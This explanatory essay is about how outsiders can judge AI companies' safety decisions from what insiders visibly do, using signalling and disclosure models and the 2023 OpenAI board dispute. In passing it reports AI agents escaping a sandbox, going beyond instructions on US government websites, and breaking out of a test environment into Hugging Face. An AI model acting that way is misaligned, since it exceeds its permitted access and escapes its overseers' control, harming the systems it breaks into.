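# How outsiders judge safety decisions at AI companies from what insiders visibly do

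## The problem: hidden reasons and visible choices

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their boards and executives decide when to train a new system, when to release it and when to stop. Sometimes they act because they think the alternative is dangerous, or other people believe that was the reason. Employees, investors, regulators and the public then have to judge the decision, often without seeing the evidence behind it. But they can see which people close to the decision resign, sign a letter or say nothing.

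In the best-known case, OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November 2023 that its board had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and within days the company took Altman back.

Leaders sometimes state their reasons publicly. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company stopped training again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, and promised to resume only with additional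 safeguards. Steps like these are called safety-motivated governance actions here. The term covers decisions by a company's leadership, such as a dismissal, pause or veto, that the leaders say, or others believe, are meant to reduce risk from AI. It includes what others believe because people often dispute whether risk was the motive.

A company can explain its decisions in part. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of its August 2026 risk report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October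 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its findings, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is a person with access to a company's non-public information, such as an employee, executive or director. An outsider is a person who must judge a decision without that access. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. They said the companies then had only weak duties to share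 some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

Employees of a company are not insiders to every decision it makes. An engineer may know exactly how a model behaved in testing but not why the directors dismissed the chief executive. Few people were even partly informed when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, had written a memo about Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent it only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman would otherwise make the discussions disappear. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that the management team learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI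 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified in 2026 that he had no warning and could not get clear answers from directors afterwards.

That left four directors, and whoever they had consulted, who knew the board's reasons in a company of more than 700 people. Most employees therefore made their own choices without knowing those reasons. They did know what their managers were like, whether safety work got the resources it needed, and what their shares were worth. Some of that knowledge is relevant to safety, but very little of it concerns what the directors had read.

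### Four questions about one decision

People who argue over such a decision are often arguing about different things. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) separates three standards for the use of power. The "what" question is whether the power serves a justified end. The "how" question is whether the powerful follow proper procedure, which means that they keep within limits, apply known rules consistently, let people see and answer the evidence behind decisions against them, and can be held to account. The "who" question is whether these are the right people to decide, and Lazar denies that competence alone gives anyone the right to do so.

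Lazar had in mind governments and platforms that govern people through software. A board that dismisses an executive exercises a much narrower power, but the distinction still applies. People ordinarily call a decision "legitimate" when it was within the decider's authority, fairly made and supported by good reasons (Lazar uses the word only for procedure). A decision can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

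People who accept the same findings about OpenAI's dismissal of Altman can still disagree about whether it was legitimate, depending on whether they are judging the board's authority, its procedure or its reasons. After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion. It also found that the directors had moved on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found a real breakdown of trust, but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

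The fourth question, and the most important for anyone interested in AI risk, is whether safety was the reason. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* collected the mixed accounts that insiders gave at the time. Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure that OpenAI's technology "benefits all of humanity". The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, ruled out safety "definitively", and so did Emmett Shear, whom the board had just installed as interim chief executive. Lightcap was on the management team that had first heard of the dismissal from the announcement. He may have spoken to directors by the time he ruled out safety, but we can't infer that from his confidence.

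Safety and candour are also harder to separate than these denials suggest. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. If that is right, a complaint about candour was partly about safety oversight. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in 2026 that the directors who voted for dismissal doubted they could trust what he told them, and that the stakes were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman disputes the charge, and testified at the same trial, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

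What insiders do helps outsiders answer some of these questions much more than others. Their actions reveal almost nothing about formal authority, which outsiders can look up in a charter or ask a lawyer about. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Elon Musk's lawyers paid to testify in that trial, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and no number of signatures would change that answer. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) raises the larger question of on what basis AI companies should think themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology at all, which signatures could not settle either. Staff can protest against an unfair procedure without knowing the reasons behind the decision. Outsiders need what insiders know only to judge the reasons themselves, including whether safety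 was among them.

Lazar argues for a publicity requirement, under which those who authorise governing power must be able to find out whether the powerful are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He asks that the powerful be able to explain a decision when called on, not that they explain every one. AI companies can object, as most institutions cannot, that some of their evidence could help a competitor build a dangerous system sooner. Giving an evaluator private access partly meets that objection, but the public then has to trust the evaluator.

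### What outsiders can see

Seven kinds of choice come up again and again.

| Visible choice | What it could mean about safety | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning | The person saw a danger, or gave up hope of reducing it | Loyalty to a colleague, a better offer, exhaustion |
| Staying | The risks look tolerable, or easier to reduce from within | Pay, unsold shares, attachment to the team |
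| Signing a joint letter | The person shares the complaint in it | Pressure from colleagues, money at stake |
| Endorsing a leader or decision | Confidence that rests on inside knowledge | The duties of an office, hope of favour |
| Refusing to sign, endorse or carry out an order | Doubt strong enough to make the person stand out | A personal quarrel, plain caution |
| Staying silent | The person has nothing to report | A contract, fear of retaliation, ignorance |
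| Selling shares | Doubt about the company's future | A need for cash, a rare chance to sell |

Resignations get the most attention and vary the most. Brockman quit within hours of Altman's dismissal, apparently in solidarity, Fortune (2023) reported. His exit was a protest against the board and gave outsiders no information about danger. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for keeping highly capable future systems under human control, left in May 2024, complaining that management would not give the team the resources it had promised. He joined the rival company Anthropic the same month, according to Fortune (2024). The new job doesn't show that his complaint was insincere, because a researcher who meant it would also have looked for somewhere else to do the work. When three senior figures announced their departures from OpenAI on one day that September, Altman called the moves amicable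 and uncoordinated, Fortune (2024) noted. Outsiders could not tell from the number of departures alone whether the three shared a reason.

Signing a letter shows support for its demand, but not necessarily for anything more. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, signed the staff letter of November 2023 that called for Altman's return. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others. She could have distrusted Altman and still thought that the company would fall apart without him.

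Financial motives make both signing and selling harder to interpret. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the dismissal derailed a planned tender offer in which investors would have bought employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. Staff could not otherwise trade those shares, so they had a financial reason to want the dismissal reversed, whatever they thought about risk. An employee who sells in such an offer may be doing so only because chances to sell are rare.

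Silence is the hardest choice for outsiders to interpret. Whistleblower Network News recorded that the *Right to Warn* letter appeared after the news that OpenAI had used restrictive non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The letter's signatories wrote that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Seven of the thirteen gave their names, but all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. An outsider counting public critics among OpenAI's current staff that week would have missed all four.

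People who endorse a decision have better access to information than outsiders, but they also have more at stake. OpenAI's new board declared full confidence in Altman after hearing WilmerHale's findings, so its members knew far more than the public did. But most of them had joined only after the old board's defeat.

### From a choice to a probability

A private signal is a piece of evidence that one person has and others cannot see, such as a test result or a remark in a meeting. Outsiders see only the choice that follows. To work out what it is worth they need two numbers. The prior odds are the odds they would have put on a claim before they saw the choice. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the choice is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins the two:

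posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a board acted on a real safety problem, which means prior odds of 1:1. Then a senior researcher resigns. If the chance of that resignation was 30% with a real problem and 10% without one, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the posterior odds are 3:1. By the formula in Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem*, those odds equal a probability of 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. These figures are invented, but resignation chances of 3% and 1% would give the same result because only their ratio matters.

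A conclusion depends on the starting odds as much as on the evidence. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) uses the example of a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, again a ratio of 3. If there is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, a positive result gives odds of 3:4 that the patient is sick, or a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

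A likelihood ratio also applies to a single claim. The resignation that triples the odds of a real safety problem may be equally likely whether or not the board had the authority to act. If so, its ratio for the claim that the board had that authority is 1, and the odds of that claim don't change.

The likelihood ratios of several choices multiply if each person decided independently, on their own evidence. Two researchers' resignations with a ratio of 3 each would then take even odds to 9:1, or a probability of 90%. If the second researcher would have resigned after the first whatever their own evidence showed, the second resignation adds no information and the probability stays at 75%.

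Economists distinguish a herd, which is a run of identical choices whatever the cause, from an information cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own private information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, warn that writers use "herding" in several senses. The distinction matters because people who can see one another's evidence will also end up acting alike, and in the paper's basic model they end up right. If they see only one another's actions, they may all settle on the wrong choice, although even a little new information can break such a run. An outsider who sees several hundred matching signatures can tell that there is a herd, but not whether shared evidence, a shared interest or a cascade produced it.

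## How much one insider's choice can reveal

One signature is easier to interpret than several hundred because an outsider can ask what the signer could have known, what they lost by signing, and whether they would have signed anyway for an unrelated reason.

An insider's choice can't reveal information the insider didn't have. Most of the OpenAI employees who signed the staff letter of November 2023 did not know the directors' reasons, so their signatures reveal little about whether those reasons were good, even if the signers were sincere.

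### Why cost matters

Economists have a standard account of how an action can convince people when words would not. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence considered employers who cannot tell how productive workers are before hiring them. Suppose a more productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive one is worth 1. Schooling makes neither of them more productive, but the less productive worker finds it harder. An amount *y* of schooling costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive one *y*/2.

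Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y\** raises a worker's pay by 1. That schooling costs a less productive worker *y\**, which isn't worthwhile if *y\** is above 1. It costs a more productive worker *y\**/2, which is worthwhile if *y\** is below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the schooling, and employers who expected educated workers to be more productive turn out to be right.

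Schooling works as a signal here because it is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, both would get it or neither would, and employers would learn nothing. So knowing how much money someone gave up by resigning is not enough to tell outsiders what that person believes. Suppose that leaving a company means forfeiting $2 million in shares. A researcher who believes the work is dangerous would give up $3 million to stop doing it. A colleague who thinks the work is safe would gain only some flattering press coverage, worth perhaps $100,000 to them, so only the worried researcher leaves. If a rival company then offers to replace the lost shares, leaving costs nothing and the colleague may go too. These sums are invented, but real resignations are hard to interpret for the same reason, because outsiders seldom know what the next employer offered or how rich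 the person already was.

Signals also lose their value when they become easy to send. A tailored cover letter used to take effort that only a keen applicant would make, but a language model can now write one in seconds.

A signal need not be intentional. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that companies cannot choose which of their visible actions others will treat as evidence about their ethics. Rosenstock suggests asking about "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. This question is also useful for individuals. Someone who leaves without making a statement or giving interviews is less likely to be performing for an audience, although outsiders then have to guess why they left.

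### What cheap talk can convey

Most of what insiders offer the public is talk. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself harm the speaker, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests partly differ from the listener's. In their model, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges become fewer and wider as the interests move apart.

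Suppose an executive knows how risky a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and outsiders initially consider every value equally likely. Outsiders want to respond in proportion to the true risk, but the executive wants them to respond as if it were 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted. If outsiders believed exact figures, the executive would understate them, so outsiders can't rely on them. They can still believe a message that the risk is high, meaning above 0.7, or that it is not high, meaning below 0.7. They respond to each message with the middle of its range, which is 0.85 or 0.35. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the executive wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the messages. The executive therefore prefers to warn when the risk is above 0.7 and to reassure when it is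 below.

The reassuring message covers 70% of the scale and the warning only 30%, so the warning is more precise. It also runs against the executive's interest.

In this example, the number of usable messages is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, where *b* is the gap between what the two sides want. A gap of 0.01 allows seven messages, a gap of 0.1 allows two, and at 0.25 or more outsiders learn nothing from what the executive says. These are upper limits, since outsiders may ignore everything they hear, and an executive who expects that has no reason to choose words carefully. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the 1982 paper's proof but confirmed its theorem in a corrigendum.

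When OpenAI's chief operating officer ruled out safety "definitively" as the reason for Altman's dismissal, the word "definitively" added little, because an executive trying to calm customers and staff could have used it whether or not the claim was true. Outsiders would have learned more from knowing how far the speaker's interests differed from their own. That difference is given in the model, but in practice outsiders have to estimate it.

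### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this reasoning to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for policymakers who need to judge what governments and companies intend. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. They distinguished four mechanisms, which the political scientist Kai Quek had derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) from two distinctions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. The last column below extends the scheme to individual insiders.

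| Mechanism | How the cost works | AI example from the CSET paper | What an insider might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Falls later, and only on a sender who breaks the commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Promise in public to resign if the company skips a safety test |
| Sunk costs | Paid at the start and gone whatever happens | Large investments in testing facilities | Forfeit shares by leaving |
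| Installment costs | Falls later, whatever happens | Sustained verification of AI systems | Commit to years of lower-paid work elsewhere |
| Reducible costs | Paid at the start, but later conduct can offset it | Investment in more interpretable models | Pay a lawyer to prepare a complaint, and recover the fee only by pursuing it |

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. All four mechanisms raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. The experiments measured what the audience believed, so they can't establish which signals are honest.

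For their case study of private companies, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's tests. Researchers interested in those risks received it well. But the three authors thought it was less successful as a sign of OpenAI's general commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through review faster.

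Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The authors classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost and thought the delay made its commitment to safety more credible. They wrote that Anthropic was showing that it wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. NDTV reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account in a 2026 podcast. He said the company had an early Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back to avoid setting off a race and lost its market lead as a result.

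The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may also delay a product that is unfinished or because it lacks the computers to serve customers. Outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose. Amodei's later account fits the safety explanation, but it also makes the company look good.

Even a sincere signal of intent can go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four mechanisms to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles: the sender may later gain so much power that the old costs look trivial, and its aims or leaders may change. Both obstacles also apply to companies, so Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of what its leaders wanted in 2022 than of what they would do with much more money at stake.

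The OpenAI board's power to fire Altman was a tied-hands signal that was later tested. Dewey Murdick of CSET told Axios (2023) that Altman had often reassured governments by citing this power, which Murdick called a costly signal. The board did fire Altman, but he was back within days, so anyone who had found the arrangement reassuring had to revise their estimate of how severe the penalty was.

Toner was one of the directors who fired Altman, and *Decoding Intentions* had already caused trouble between them. According to Futurism, relaying a New York Times report, Altman reprimanded Toner by email, writing that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, citing the same newspaper, reported that Altman then tried to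 remove Toner from the board. According to The Decoder, a source told The New Yorker that Altman had falsely told some directors that others supported the removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative.

The paper was not the whole explanation for the dismissal. In their coverage of the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI for The Verge, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported Toner's testimony that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, led to it, not any one action. Toner had accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview two years earlier, as Fortune reported. By then Toner had lost the board seat and had a reputation to defend, so the interview alone was weak evidence. Repeating the accusation under oath made it more credible, because a witness who knowingly lies risks prosecution. But Altman faced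 the same risk when he testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board. The risk of prosecution deters deliberate lies, but two honest witnesses may still remember the same events differently.

### A signature under pressure

A simple model shows how much other motives weaken a signal. Suppose a board makes a contested decision and staff circulate a protest against it. A share *m* of the staff will sign regardless of what they know, because of money, loyalty or pressure from colleagues. The rest each have a private signal that is correct with probability *q*, and they sign only if it indicates the decision was unsound.

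If the decision really was unsound, a randomly chosen employee signs with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*. If it was sound, the only other signatures come from people whose private signal misled them, and the probability is *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*). The likelihood ratio of one signature, as evidence that the decision was unsound, is therefore

[*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*] / [*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*)]

Employees who refuse must have had a signal that the decision was sound. They refuse with probability (1 − *m*)*q* if it was sound and (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*) if it was not. The factor (1 − *m*) cancels, which leaves a ratio of *q*/(1 − *q*) in favour of the decision. With *q* = 0.7 the figures are:

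| Share who sign regardless (*m*) | Ratio of a signature, for "unsound" | Chance of refusing if sound | Chance of refusing if unsound | Ratio of a refusal, for "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 56% | 24% | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 35% | 15% | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 14% | 6% | 2.33 |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.33 |

An outsider who starts at even odds and sees one signature should move to 70% if nobody signs automatically, but only to about 52% if four in five insiders do. A refusal should move the outsider to 70% in the other direction in both cases.

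Better information makes a signature only slightly stronger evidence. Even if everyone who consults their private signal is always right, the ratio of a signature cannot exceed 1/*m*, which is 1.25 when *m* is 0.8. A well-informed executive's signature is poor evidence if that executive would almost certainly have signed anyway. Outsiders can do better by estimating *m* separately for each person. It is probably higher for someone with millions in unsold shares than for someone who joined last month and owns none.

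An insider's choice is most informative when it goes against the prevailing pressure, which varies with the setting. During a staff revolt, employees are under pressure to sign the protest letter, so declining tells outsiders more. When contracts and fear of retaliation keep people quiet, a public warning is the more informative choice. The OpenAI employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024 acted against that pressure, though signing anonymously reduced their personal risk.

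The strong result for refusals depends on an assumption that is easy to miss: nobody refuses for any other reason. Real people do. Some are friends of the directors, some never sign petitions, and some are on holiday with their phones off. Let a share *r* of the staff refuse whatever they know. The ratio of a refusal becomes

[*r* + (1 − *m* − *r*)*q*] / [*r* + (1 − *m* − *r*)(1 − *q*)]

With *m* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, an *r* of just 0.05 cuts the ratio from 2.33 to 1.63. At 0.1 the ratio is 1.31, and at 0.2 it is 1, because nobody is left who acts on evidence. With no pressure to sign (*m* = 0), the same 10% of automatic refusers reduce the ratio only to 1.97, because most refusals still come from people acting on what they know. Strong pressure leaves so few informed refusals that a few eccentrics or loyalists can outnumber them. An outsider should therefore find out whether a lone refuser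 had some private reason to hold out before treating that person as a well-informed dissenter.

The model also covers only one employee at a time, not hundreds who can see one another sign.

### Endorsements against interest

An endorser with a known leaning can be more useful than a neutral one, as Randall Calvert argued in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), a model of political advice. An adviser who already favours an option will recommend it on weak evidence, so the recommendation reveals little, but will reject it only on strong evidence, so a rejection can be enough to change a decision. Suppose a company's head of sales would approve 95% of safe releases and 80% of unsafe ones. Approval is then only 1.19 times as likely for a safe release as for an unsafe one. An objection is four times as likely for an unsafe release as for a safe one, since the head of sales objects to 20%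 of unsafe releases and 5% of safe ones.

Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi applied similar reasoning to politicians in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). Voters often cannot tell whether a policy suits the circumstances or merely the politician's taste. When a president with a long anti-communist record seeks better relations with communist China, taste is an unlikely explanation, so voters have more reason to think that circumstances call for it. A president who had always wanted friendlier relations would have had more trouble persuading voters to support the same policy.

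AI companies employ some people who lean towards caution and others who lean towards release. A researcher who has warned of catastrophe for years and then supports a release is more persuasive than a sales executive who supports it. But the researcher may also own shares in the company, which would give them a financial reason to support the release despite their professional caution. An endorsement goes against interest only if it goes against the stronger of the two motives. Toner's praise of Anthropic is hard to judge for the same reason, because it was awkward for a director of OpenAI, but publishing such judgements was part of Toner's job at CSET.

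Voters seem to make allowances of this kind. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They used surveys that polled hundreds of people a day and asked which paper each person read most. Their data covered 32,014 voters, with 166 endorsing newspapers in 2000 and 212 in 2004. People tend to choose papers they already agree with, so the researchers used the date of each endorsement to compare a paper's readers before and after it. Only 12% of the sample answered after the endorsement.

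They first estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, given its owner and its readers' prior views. They then scored each endorsement by how much it should change a rational reader's mind. They estimated that the New York Times had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, so its endorsement of him scored only about 0.2. An endorsement of George W. Bush would have scored about 1.75, roughly nine times as high.

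The more surprising endorsements had more influence. The Denver Post, which had only a 35% chance of endorsing Gore, endorsed him and persuaded an estimated 3.1% of its readers, compared with 0.5% for The New York Times. When Knight and Chiang ignored credibility and counted all endorsements alike, they found no statistically significant effect. When they included both measures, only credibility mattered, as expected if readers fully discount a newspaper's bias.

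The result is not especially robust. It was significant for 2004 but not for 2000 alone, and it weakened when the economists allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend. *The Influence of Biased Local Newspaper Endorsements* (2023) offers some support from different data. It compares county vote shares in elections for governor and the Senate and puts the effect of a credible endorsement at about 1.3 percentage points.

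Both studies measured whether endorsements changed votes, but neither tested whether the surprising endorsements were right more often, which is what someone judging an AI company would most like to know. Readers can also infer a newspaper's leaning from its owner, its audience and decades of past endorsements, whereas many employees of AI companies have no public record before they sign or resign.

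## What can be inferred when leaders withhold their reasons

When leaders make a contested decision, outsiders can see whether they choose to explain it. Leaders with strong evidence would normally want to show it, so when they show none, outsiders have some reason to suspect that the evidence is weak. How strongly outsiders should suspect this depends on what other reasons the leaders might have for staying quiet.

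### Why silence looks bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument separately in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, but cannot fake the proof. They concluded that buyers learn the quality even if no law makes the seller reveal it.

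A board that has dismissed a chief executive is in a similar position. Suppose the strength of its reasons is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the board wants outsiders to rate that strength as highly as possible. It can show its evidence or say nothing.

1. Outsiders first assume that a silent board is an average one, with reasons worth 50.
2. Every board with reasons above 50 then gains by showing them.
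3. Only boards below 50 are still silent, so outsiders lower their estimate to 25.
4. Boards between 25 and 50 now gain by speaking, and the estimate for a silent board falls to 12.5.

The steps repeat until outsiders infer that any board that stays silent has worthless reasons. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't depend on boards being naturally honest, because each one discloses its reasons only to avoid being mistaken for a board with worse ones.

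Outsiders can infer that a board is withholding unfavorable evidence only if they know it has evidence, could check that evidence if they saw it, and are suspicious enough to draw the conclusion. Disclosing the evidence must also have no downside. In real disputes, at least one of these conditions usually fails.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost to disclosure, because what managers reveal might help a competitor. Suppose a board loses 20 points by showing its evidence. A board with reasons worth 40 then nets 20 by speaking. It also gets 20 by staying silent, because the silent boards range from 0 to 40 and outsiders credit them with the average. Only boards above 40 therefore speak. In this example the dividing line is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 even the board with the best reasons stays silent.

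Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models a different obstacle. Disclosure costs nothing, but outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has anything to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. The same calculation applies to a board that has evidence but is forbidden to show it by a lawyer, a contract or a security rule, provided that outsiders cannot tell which boards face such a ban and that the ban is equally likely whether the board's reasons are strong or weak.

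If a share *n* of boards cannot show their reasons, outsiders should value a silent board's reasons at 100 × √*n*/(1 + √*n*). The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of silence as evidence that the reasons are weak (below 50), which is 2/√*n* − 1.

| Share of boards unable to show their reasons | Value of a silent board's reasons | Ratio of silence, for "weak reasons" |
|---|---|---|
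| 1% | 9 | 19 |
| 4% | 17 | 9 |
| 25% | 33 | 3 |
| 64% | 44 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 1 |

If a quarter of boards are unable to speak, half of all boards are silent, and half of those are silent because they cannot speak. An outsider who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a board's reasons are weak should still raise that to 75% if the board is silent. If 64% of boards are unable to speak, the same outsider should raise it only to 60%.

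To interpret silence, outsiders need to know how common restrictions on speaking are and whether the silent party could lift them. These restrictions can bind a company's critics as well as its board. When the *Right to Warn* letter came out in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. Their confidentiality agreements can excuse that silence, but they are a poor excuse for the company, which wrote them and can release people from them.

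The strongest reasons for a decision about AI risk may be the hardest to publish. A board that halted a model because it gave good instructions for making a weapon could hardly publish those instructions. Suppose the quarter of boards that cannot speak have reasons averaging 80, while the rest are spread evenly as before. The reasons of silent boards then average about 47, which is close to neutral. That is still below the average for all boards, 57.5. In models of this kind it always will be, because every board that speaks has stronger reasons than the average silent one.

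### How people treat silence and explanations

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory test of unravelling. One participant, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second participant or stay silent, but could not lie. The second participant then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one.

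Senders showed high numbers and tended to hide low ones. Guessers should have treated silence as a sign of a very low number, but without repeated feedback many guessed too high. Senders' predictions of the guesses were accurate on average, so those who hid low numbers were taking advantage of a real mistake.

Film distributors similarly refuse to show some films to critics before they open, usually because the films are poor. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films and estimated that doing so raised American box-office revenue by 20–30%, as one would expect if some filmgoers don't take the missing reviews as a warning.

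Both results suggest that people are too trusting of silence, but the experiments excluded every innocent reason for it. People who are used to others staying silent on legal advice or to protect confidential information might reasonably be more lenient. The finding that guessers needed feedback to improve is more worrying for anyone judging AI companies, because outsiders seldom find out what a silent board knew.

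Researchers who study fairness at work examine how an explanation changes people's feelings about a decision that affects them. In *To Justify or Excuse?* (2003), John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt combined 54 independent samples and found that explanations improved judgements of fairness and reduced retaliation. Explanations helped most when the outcome was bad for the person receiving them. Excuses, in which leaders say that circumstances left them no choice, worked better than justifications, in which leaders accept responsibility and defend the decision.

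Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) describes a field test at a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. At one plant, managers explained the cut at length and expressed regret. At the other, they held a short meeting and gave little explanation. Theft rose at both plants, but it rose more at the second. Only one plant received each treatment, so other differences between the plants could have contributed.

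Fair treatment also seems to matter when people lose their jobs. Joel Brockner's *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair* (2006) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 former employees. Of those who thought the process had been very fair, 1% sued for wrongful termination, compared with 17% of those who thought it very unfair. Some of those who thought it unfair presumably sued because their employers really had wronged them.

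An explanation can also persuade people without giving them any information. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had people ask strangers at a photocopier if they could go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of strangers agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if told only that the person had "to make copies". With twenty pages, 24% agreed if given no reason, 42% if told of the rush, and 24% if given the empty reason, which no longer helped. The experiment measured compliance, not fairness, but it suggests that people consider a reason more carefully when more is at stake.

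None of this research shows that well-explained decisions are better. A board could offend everyone by withholding excellent reasons, or avoid any objection by presenting poor ones well.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

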